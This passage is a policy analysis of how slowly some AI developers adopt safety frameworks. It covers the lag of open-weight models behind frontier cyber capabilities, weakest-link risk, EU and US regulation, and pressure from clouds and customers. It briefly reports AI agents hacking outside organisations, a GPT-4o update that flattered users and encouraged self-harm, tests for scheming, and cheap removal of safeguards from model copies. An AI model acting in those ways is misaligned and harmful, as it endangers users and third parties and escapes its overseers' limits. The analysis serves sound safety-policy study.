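Open weights let independent researchers study DeepSeek's R1, but Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers impose legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing. Tests before release also matter more for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss in the same way.

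The cost of safety testing may deter small developers more than large ones, because testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon presumably costs about the same whoever built it. Cost may also have deterred sponsors with few clinical trials.

### A newer developer that accepted tests early

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded in 2025, arranged outside tests before releasing an open-weight model called Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, describes how four organisations got early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

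The company also ran its own tests and trained the model further to find out the worst it could do. Casper and colleagues reviewed ten popular models and found a comparable test for only one. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a relative standard, like DeepSeek's tiers, and it was fairly easy to meet because Inkling was not among the most capable models.

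Thinking Machines Lab proposes to open access to more dangerous models in stages. Users might at first be able to use a model only on monitored servers, or customise it there without receiving the weights. The company could also give vetted security teams access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It would widen access only when the evidence supported it, and a model it initially held back might become safe enough to release once defences improved.

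The company acknowledges that although defenders need capable models to prepare, each expansion of access under this plan also admits more people who might misuse the models. The plan also relies on the developer's own judgment of the evidence, and commercial pressure could lead the developer to accept weak evidence. Its advantage is that every step before releasing the weights is reversible.

Like other newcomers, Thinking Machines is a late adopter if we count from 2023, but an early one if we count from its own model. A new company can include testing in its first release plans without having to change an existing routine, as an older company would.

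### What predicts lateness?

The transparency scores allow a rough comparison of developers by size, openness and country. We calculated the averages below. The last column excludes IBM because its score of 95 raises the average of any group that includes it.

| Comparison | Average scores | Without IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights / closed weights | 50 / 35 | 39 / 35 |
| Established firm / start-up | 41 / 40 | 30 / 40 |
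| United States / elsewhere | 43 / 36 | 37 / 36 |
| Sells mainly to businesses / other | 68 / 29 | 59 / 29 |
| Prepared its own report / did not | 54 / 25 | 47 / 25 |

With IBM excluded, openness and country predict little, and start-ups do better than established firms. Wan and colleagues report a wider gap in favour of established firms, 46 to 36, but their figure seems to count xAI as a start-up although they list it as established. Business model makes a large difference here, but the results for agents suggest that this difference does not extend to safety. The gap between companies that prepared a report and those that did not is also large, but it does not explain why some were willing to prepare one.

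Size seems to matter more for outside testing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% in the White House study, compared with 41% for the other signatories. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had documented third-party tests of their agents. But money alone is not enough, since Apple came last among the White House signatories and Alibaba got an F for risk assessment.

Safety reporting varies somewhat by country. Besides the regional split in data curation, Staufer and colleagues found a published safety or trust framework for only one of the five agents from Chinese companies, compared with half of all 30 agents. They counted a wider range of documents than METR does. But the Future of Life Institute gave its lowest overall grade to Mistral, a French company, and also failed xAI, an American one.

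Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to company choice, because firms under similar pressures disclose very different amounts. That is plausible, but "choice" can simply label whatever the other factors don't explain. It helps with prediction only if a company behaves consistently. Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral lagged consistently on both frameworks and testing until mid-2026. IBM was inconsistent, as were Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which published frameworks but declined to take part in the transparency index. AI companies' rankings seem to vary more from one norm to the next than countries' rankings, which were very similar across technologies.

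A company's record, especially on the same norm, is still a better guide than its size, openness or country. But some companies that have disclosed nothing may do so as soon as somebody asks. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence from 11 of 16 companies on how they protected their model weights from theft. In the transparency index a year later, eight of 13 companies disclosed such measures, and Wan and colleagues say some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure the effect of asking.

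### The developers nobody sampled

None of these studies covers ordinary small developers. The agent index included only products that had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or whose developer was worth $1 billion or already on a list of significant AI companies. The transparency index left out universities and non-profits. The larger sample of 500 model cards covers far fewer than 500 developers, since Qwen models alone make up 19% of it, and it includes only very popular models. Popularity made no difference to documentation among the top 500, but documentation could still be much worse among less popular models.

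Hugging Face may receive thousands of new models a day, according to Casper and colleagues, and many are modified copies of existing ones. Thousands of the text models there are copies trained specifically to remove the safeguards. The people who publish these intend to defeat the safety norm, so they are not late adopters of it. Others may have made a harmless change and kept the original model card, which no longer describes what the model does. Chae and colleagues propose that anyone who modifies a model should test it again and update the card.

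A random sample of all uploads would show how common safety reporting is among small developers, but researchers would have to decide how to weight each upload. If every model counted equally, most of the late adopters would be hobby projects that almost nobody uses. Weighting models by downloads would again make the result depend mainly on a few well-known companies.

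## Do dangerous capabilities reach laggards before safety standards do?

A developer without a safety framework poses little severe risk while its models are weak. The risk grows as its models catch up with the leaders', and the best open-weight models now catch up in about three to seven months. Companies that missed the first wave of safety frameworks have taken far longer than that to publish one, so most of them will probably reach a newly dangerous capability before they publish a framework.

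### How far behind are open-weight models?

To measure capability lag, researchers usually test an open-weight model, look back to find when a closed model first scored as well, and count the months between the two releases. If an open-weight model released on 1 June scores 60, and the first closed model to score 60 came out on 1 February, the lag is four months.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published such a comparison for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, some suitable for novices and others that usually need ten years' experience. It also tested them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack without help. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

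The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one general index of ability. It also has a cyber index, which draws on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can build working attacks (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on the cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

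| Estimate | Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | At least 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General index | 4 on average |
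| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | General index | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon) | General index | 6 |

AISI summarises its July results as a lag of four to seven months. Others have reached similar figures with different data. Lyptus Research used the length of cyber tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, gives about 4.4 months.

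The estimated lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, one of the few analyses to separate public from private benchmarks, covers 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may understate the lag because developers may have tuned their models to them. AISI's figures could overstate it, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

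The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models. Companies may have had equally good private models earlier, which would make the true lag longer.

The gap shows no clear trend. The cyber gap has narrowed from AISI's figure of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. In June 2026, Dborin drew a straight line through one index in *Prediction* (2026) and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take this seriously, because the average over 18 benchmarks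 had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's figure was three months.

Even with a steady lag, danger can increase suddenly if the leaders have made a sudden advance. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat that jump, but they since have. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the Moonshot model with a closed model from June on three new ranges and concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

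### The exposed period

A laggard is exposed if it can build a dangerous model before it has a policy for handling one. We define its exposed period as

exposed period = date it adopts the standard − date it reaches the capability,

where the capability is one that leading developers treat as dangerous. A negative result means that the standard arrived first. Since a laggard reaches the capability some months after the leaders do, the same quantity is

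exposed period = adoption lag − head start − capability lag.

The head start is the time between the first safety framework, in September 2023, and the first leading model with the capability.

Hacking is a usable case because a leading developer visibly acted on the danger. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain that the company at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. In the same month, April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. A capability lag of four to seven months would have brought DeepSeek to that level between August and November 2026. DeepSeek's adoption lag of 39 months, counted from September 2023, ends in December 2026, so its exposed period is one to four months.

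This estimate assumes that DeepSeek keeps pace with the best open-weight developers, but it did not do so on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as a closed model released seven months earlier. With a lag of at least seven months, DeepSeek would have reached the April level in November at the earliest, and its policy may have come before that.

Other open-weight developers seem to have reached this capability sooner. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, completed the simulated attack, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That was less than four months after Mythos Preview. But completing an attack is easier than matching the leaders, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model significantly below the newest frontier models on the same network.

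Zhipu followed in August with GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues compare to Mythos Preview in ability to build complete attacks. They work for a competitor of Zhipu, but Barry's index also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Zhipu had no published safety framework in June. If it still has none, its exposed period has lasted three to four months and has no end date.

### Other starting events

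The answer for DeepSeek depends on the capability. This table applies AISI's range of four to seven months to three starting events. The last column is our calculation and again assumes that DeepSeek keeps pace with the best open-weight developers.

| Starting event | Leaders | Open-weight models expected | DeepSeek's exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones | April 2026 | August to November 2026 | 1 to 4 months |
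| Matching Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges | June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 | −1 to 2 months |
| Completing Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range | December 2026 | April to July 2027 | −7 to −4 months |

The last row uses the date of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), although the ability may be slightly older. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave any route open. By this measure, DeepSeek adopted its policy several months early.

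An earlier starting event would make DeepSeek look much later. Models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months that year, so open-weight models would have followed between July 2025 and October 2026. That would give DeepSeek an exposed period of two to 17 months. But it is less clear that leading developers treated that ability as dangerous.

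DeepSeek is also an unusual laggard because it has published something. Since the Paris summit, companies without a framework have published one at a rate of roughly 1% a month. At that rate, a company that has published nothing has roughly a 4% to 7% chance of adopting a framework in the four to seven months after leaders reach a new dangerous capability.

| Chance of publishing in a given month | Chance of publishing within 4 months | Within 7 months |
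|---|---|---|
| 1% (close to the recent rate) | 4% | 7% |
| 4.4% (top of the 95% interval for the recent rate) | 16% | 27% |
| 8% (average that includes the rush before Paris) | 28% | 44% |

Even at the highest rate, a laggard would reach the capability first more often than not. These figures assume that a company's progress doesn't affect its decision to publish, which may be too pessimistic. A developer close to the frontier attracts more attention from governments and customers than a weak one, and its staff have more reason to worry.

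In practice, the exposure also continues after a policy is published, because DeepSeek still has to test a model under its new rules and hold back the weights if the results are bad. If its next major release came in March 2027, measuring the exposed period to the policy's first use would make it three months longer. Liu writes that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

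### The weakest link

Even if most developers are careful, attackers could still have an easy time if they can choose the least careful developer's model. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in 1983 with an island whose residents each build the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising the other stretches doesn't protect the island any better.

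Hal Varian, another economist, applied the idea to the reliability of computer systems in 2004. He compared systems that depend on everyone's total effort, the least effort anyone makes, and the best effort anyone makes. Where the least effort decides the outcome, the person with the lowest benefit relative to cost sets the level for everyone. Others have no reason to do more, because extra effort would be wasted.

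Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, and we measure each developer's care by the share of harmful requests its safeguards stop. Nine developers stop 95% and one stops 20% (the numbers are invented).

| | Average care | Lowest care | Harmful requests that succeed if attackers choose at random | If all attackers choose the weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 87.5% | 20% | 12.5% | 80% |
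| The nine careful developers improve to 99% | 91.1% | 20% | 8.9% | 80% |
| The careless developer improves to 60% | 91.5% | 60% | 8.5% | 40% |

The two improvements raise average care by almost the same amount. They are about equally useful if attackers choose models at random. But if attackers look for the weakest model, only the second helps, by halving the number of successful requests.

In practice, some attackers probably look for the weakest model while others choose at random. If a quarter look for the weakest and the rest choose at random, about 29% of harmful requests succeed at the start. Improving safeguards at the nine careful developers lowers that to 27%, while improving them at the careless one lowers it to 16%. The weakest safeguards can therefore matter more than the average even when most attackers don't look for the weakest model.

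The weakest-link argument applies only to models capable enough to be dangerous. A hobbyist's small model with no safeguards is not a weak link if it can't help anyone break into a network. The capability lag therefore determines when a careless developer becomes a weak link.

The number of capable developers matters too. If each has an independent 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 41% with five developers and 88% with 20. So even if the share of developers following a norm stays the same, the chance that at least one is careless can rise as more companies learn to build powerful models.

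### Weights that nobody can recall

A careless developer that keeps its model on its own servers can end the exposure later by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. If it releases the weights, the exposure continues even after it changes its practice, and AISI describes the risk as "persistent and irreversible". OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, so there may be copies in many places.

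A short exposed period can therefore have lasting effects. If a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model on Monday and adopts an excellent policy on Tuesday, the policy covers only its later models. For an open-weight developer, the number of dangerous models it releases during the exposed period matters more than how long the period lasts.

The harm from an old model may still shrink, because software makers fix the flaws it can find and attackers move on to better models. But this depends on what other people do, and the developer cannot speed it up by changing its own policy.

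### Does harm depend on the weakest model?

An attack takes more than a capable model, so total harm may depend mainly on how many people use AI for attacks and whether they can manage the other steps. If so, a developer with few users and poor safeguards may enable less harm than a popular one whose safeguards occasionally fail.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Lambert expected more security incidents but no abrupt change. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, with little public evidence of a large change. A wave of reports of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", followed soon afterwards.

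In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is "nervous" about it, and now concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and disruptive period. The wave of reports is ambiguous evidence because a report often means that a defender found a flaw before an attacker did. Closed models were also finding flaws, so the timing doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was responsible.

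In controlled tests, GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks on the Firefox browser before users received the fixes (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

Total use probably matters most for common crimes such as fraud, where many attackers take whatever tool is at hand. The few skilled groups that could do severe damage can handle the other steps themselves and will look for the best unguarded model, so for them the weakest link probably matters most. Because safety frameworks mainly address severe harm, the weakest-link argument fits them better than it fits AI misuse in general.

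### Open weights as a defence

The same models help people who protect computer systems. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines and check confidential code without sending it to another company. It can also adapt the model to its software and rely on the model not to change. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but agree that its abilities can benefit defenders. Lambert goes further and argues that open models provide balance between attack and defence.

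Low prices help both defenders and attackers. AISI estimates that a full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With V4-Pro, a small charity could afford to test its network every week, and an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. But V4-Pro was less capable on the ranges, so more attempts would not necessarily get either of them further.

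Outside researchers who study open weights, including some at AISI, can also find flaws the developer missed, and their findings may help improve later models.

A national ban on open-weight models would leave the least safe ones available if developers in other countries kept releasing them. Hedlin (2026) therefore argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer open-weight models and share the methods, including with China. The proposal depends on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, which researchers have not yet built.

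### Time to prepare

The capability lag gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software this way. The best effort counts more than the least here, because one person who finds a flaw can make it possible for everyone to fix it.

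Defenders then have to install the fixes, and some install them late, as happened after Heartbleed. Four to seven months is enough for organisations that patch promptly, but too short for servers and old devices that nobody maintains.

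## Do laws, customers and hosts press laggard AI developers to adopt?

Most laggard developers will probably reach dangerous capabilities before they publish a safety framework, unless someone presses them to publish sooner. Laws in the European Union and California now require the developers of the largest models to manage severe risks, but they exempt most small developers and some capable ones. Cloud companies, hosting sites and large customers have accepted models from developers without a framework.

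### Who has to comply

Most of these laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of how dangerous the model could be. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two tiers in the EU's AI Act. The developer of any general-purpose model above 10^23 operations must document it and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

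The European Commission's AI Office can apply the stricter duties to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It can also waive them for a larger model, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A developer that releases its weights under an open licence is exempt from some documentation requirements, but it still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a commentary for Chinese developers, explains that the developer loses this exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

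California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold and adds a revenue test. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to CSIS, ended up with the same criteria.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | Developers of models above 10^23 operations | Document the model; have a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the AI Office designates | Also test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure the weights |
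| SB 53, all frontier developers | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with 10^26 operations | Report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers |
| SB 53, large developers | The same, with revenue above $500 million the year before | Also publish a safety framework and follow it |
| RAISE Act | As for large developers in California | Publish a more detailed framework; report incidents within 72 hours |

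The European and Californian duties would affect an adoption curve differently. California requires a published framework, while a developer can meet the EU's upper-tier duties with documents that only regulators see. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. The threat of a fine makes promises more credible but gives a late adopter a reason to promise little.

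China regulates AI by the service offered rather than the size of the model. Since August 2023, its interim measures have applied to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies must keep prohibited content out of their models' answers, and some must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not require a framework for severe risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses such risks, but it is voluntary, as are the promises that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have made in China.

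The U.S. federal government also relies on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 an executive order set up a scheme in which companies can give officials access to models before release. CSIS lists five companies with testing agreements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS mentions no exemption for American open-weight models, but one would make little difference because any developer can decline to take part. A White House pact in September also lets companies "police themselves", according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

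State laws may not last in their present form. CSIS describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create similar federal duties and override state laws on AI development for three years.

### Three developers under the same rules

Suppose three companies offer their models in Europe, California and New York (the figures are invented). A leading lab earns $20 billion a year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A mid-sized developer earns $100 million a year, has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and releases the model's weights. A small firm earns $2 million a year, downloads the mid-sized developer's model and trains it further with 10^22 operations.

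| Rule | Leading lab | Mid-sized open-weight developer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All duties | All duties, despite the open weights | Light duties at most |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | None | None |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a more detailed framework; report incidents | None | None |
| China's interim measures | Only if it serves the public there | Only if it serves the public there | Only if it serves the public there |
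| U.S. federal testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Only European law requires the mid-sized developer to manage severe risks. If the developer had used 3 × 10^24 operations, none of these rules would require this unless the AI Office designated its model.

The small firm is even further from having any duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this case the threshold is 10^25 operations, a thousand times what the firm used. Removing a model's trained refusals takes very little compute, so a modification can be dangerous while remaining far below the threshold.

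### Capable models below the threshold

DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, shows how far a capable model can fall below a fixed compute threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model underlying R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's (calculated here). The further training that produced R1 took comparatively little.

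More models will fall below these thresholds as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed for an ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would fall to California's threshold in eight months and to the EU's in about 35. If it halved every four months, these times would be four and 17 months.

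The leading labs will probably stay above the thresholds, because they tend to spend their savings on larger models, but followers can match last year's frontier models without crossing them.

Some American lawmakers have tried to cover cheap but capable models in their bills. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if their training cost at least $5 million, but the final text does not. A Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS thinks this provision is aimed at DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million.

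A revenue test creates another gap, since universities, non-profits and developers that give their weights away may never earn $500 million. In the threshold model of adoption, they can become never-adopters, because a larger fine does not affect developers the law doesn't cover. A growing start-up, however, may pass $500 million and then have to adopt.

It isn't always clear which developers exceed the compute threshold. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, counted only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and inferred that California's framework duty would reach only xAI and OpenAI. Kodama and Chen also name Google and Anthropic among the developers that Californian and EU safety rules govern. Many companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders cannot easily check.

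### Who signed the EU's code of practice?

A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The table uses the September 2026 list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 13 others |
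| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Not listed | Meta, Nvidia, G42, Samsung, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and others |

The code attracted mostly companies that already had a safety framework. Seven of the twelve Seoul signatories that had published one by December 2025 have signed at least the code's safety chapter. Only two of the other eight, IBM and Mistral, have done so. The rest aren't necessarily resisting the code, since some may not offer a large model in Europe.

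Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still obey the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the code, and may send them more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Unlike a better reputation for the whole industry, those benefits go only to companies that sign.

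The list also shrank from 28 full signatories in April 2026 to 21 in September, after eight little-known names disappeared and one joined. The Commission gives no reason on its page.

A separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by the end of July, about half of them small and recent companies, according to the European Commission. It is open to retailers and telecoms firms as well as model developers, so its total is not comparable with the other code's. Meta signed the labelling code, which suggests that it objects to a particular standard rather than to every European code. Chinese model developers stayed out of this code too, according to Huxiu.

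### The first enforcement steps

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict access to the European market. These powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

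The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. A mid-sized laggard above the threshold could therefore be fined a larger share of its turnover than a leading lab.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two groups of recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, which the Commission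 aimed at developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier, informal questions.

Enforcement therefore reached laggards within a month, but these companies lagged on copyright and training data. The Commission did not name them, so it is unclear whether any also lacked a safety framework. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine, which is stronger pressure than the Seoul commitments applied.

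The best-known safety requests went to two early adopters. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the EU AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies, probably because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that have not yet reached the market.

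A regulator that relies on disclosure will tend to notice open companies first. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The AI Office has since opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These could expose a developer that publishes nothing. But the Office's model evaluation unit started with only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

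In September a spokesman said the European Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of these reports describes a fine or a recall, and a recall would do little about open weights that companies had already downloaded.

DeepSeek's policy is one hint that the law has moved a laggard on safety. It covers almost exactly the four risks that the code requires signatories to manage, and DeepSeek published it four months after enforcement began. DeepSeek has not signed the code and may simply have used it as a template. But a company that expects to have to show compliance without signing would have good reason to write such a policy.

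### Clouds, hosts, customers and insurers

Cloud companies could refuse to host a laggard's model, but in January 2025 Microsoft and Amazon made DeepSeek's R1 available within about ten days of its release, when DeepSeek had no published safety framework. Microsoft said it had tested the model's safety. Such tests protect the cloud company's own customers, but they do not require the developer to change anything, and they do not protect people who download the weights elsewhere.

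Cloud companies could also refuse to rent computers for training. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers.

Hugging Face bans some harmful content and lets developers restrict who can download a model, but it does not require a safety framework. If Hugging Face became stricter, developers could post their weights elsewhere. Mistral has released models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies to one another, so no single host can take them down.

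Large customers have more leverage over hosted services, which need their money. But some seem to care more about price and control than about safety frameworks. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its engineering software, although Alibaba had no published framework in June 2026. The company Lindy switched from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek V4 and cut the cost of running its models by about 95%. With savings that large, a customer would need a strong reason to insist on a framework.

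A government can also weaken this pressure by restricting the safer supplier. On 12 June 2026 the U.S. government barred non-citizens from using two of Anthropic's most capable models. It later lifted the restriction, but Huxiu, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the episode made European companies worry that a foreign supplier could cut them off overnight. Companies can avoid that risk by using open-weight models, because they can keep their own copies. The restriction may therefore have moved customers away from Anthropic, which has the best-graded framework, to open-weight developers that have no framework.

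Insurers could charge careless developers more, as they do careless drivers, but so far some are moving towards excluding the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording in January 2026 that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither a reason to adopt a standard. A developer abroad that releases its model weights for free may not want American insurance at all.

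None of these companies controls a route that every open-weight developer must use, the way the main browsers controlled how websites reached their users. Cloud providers and customers can put more pressure on developers of hosted models, but few of the providers and customers described here have asked for a published framework.

### Should small developers be exempt?

One argument for exempting small developers is that compliance would take a larger share of their revenue. If staff and testing cost $1 million a year regardless of company size, compliance would take 0.005% of revenue for the leading lab in the invented example, 1% for the mid-sized developer and 50% for the small firm. The EU code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, which could cost a small company a month of sales. CSIS warns that duties on other companies in the supply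 chain could fall hardest on small businesses, and that penalties for evaluators could discourage independent researchers.

Most small developers' models also pose little risk of severe harm. If the EU's 36 evaluators had to examine every modified model on Hugging Face, they would have no time to examine the dangerous ones.

Good estimates of the cost of compliance are hard to find, but some parts are cheap. A developer below the frontier can start its framework from METR's free template, and Magic, a start-up, published a framework before Microsoft or Amazon did. Running a test can cost very little, as AISI found with DeepSeek's model, though designing tests and interpreting the results requires expensive specialists. The EU code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe enough.

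One argument against exempting smaller companies is that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Governor Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. An exempt developer with a capable model can also become the weakest link in AI safety.

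The AI Office's power to designate smaller models is a compromise between the two positions. California considered a weaker compromise in a clause that lawmakers later dropped from SB 53. It would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if small or trailing developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. The legislature would still have needed to pass a new law to cover those developers.

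Designation may come too late for open-weight models, because officials may not learn what a small developer's model can do until its weights are public. It could help to require developers above the EU's lower threshold to run a short, standard set of tests for dangerous abilities before releasing weights, and to require a full framework only from those whose models scored high. This would be a small burden for most developers, but somebody would have to keep the tests up to date and check that developers ran them honestly.
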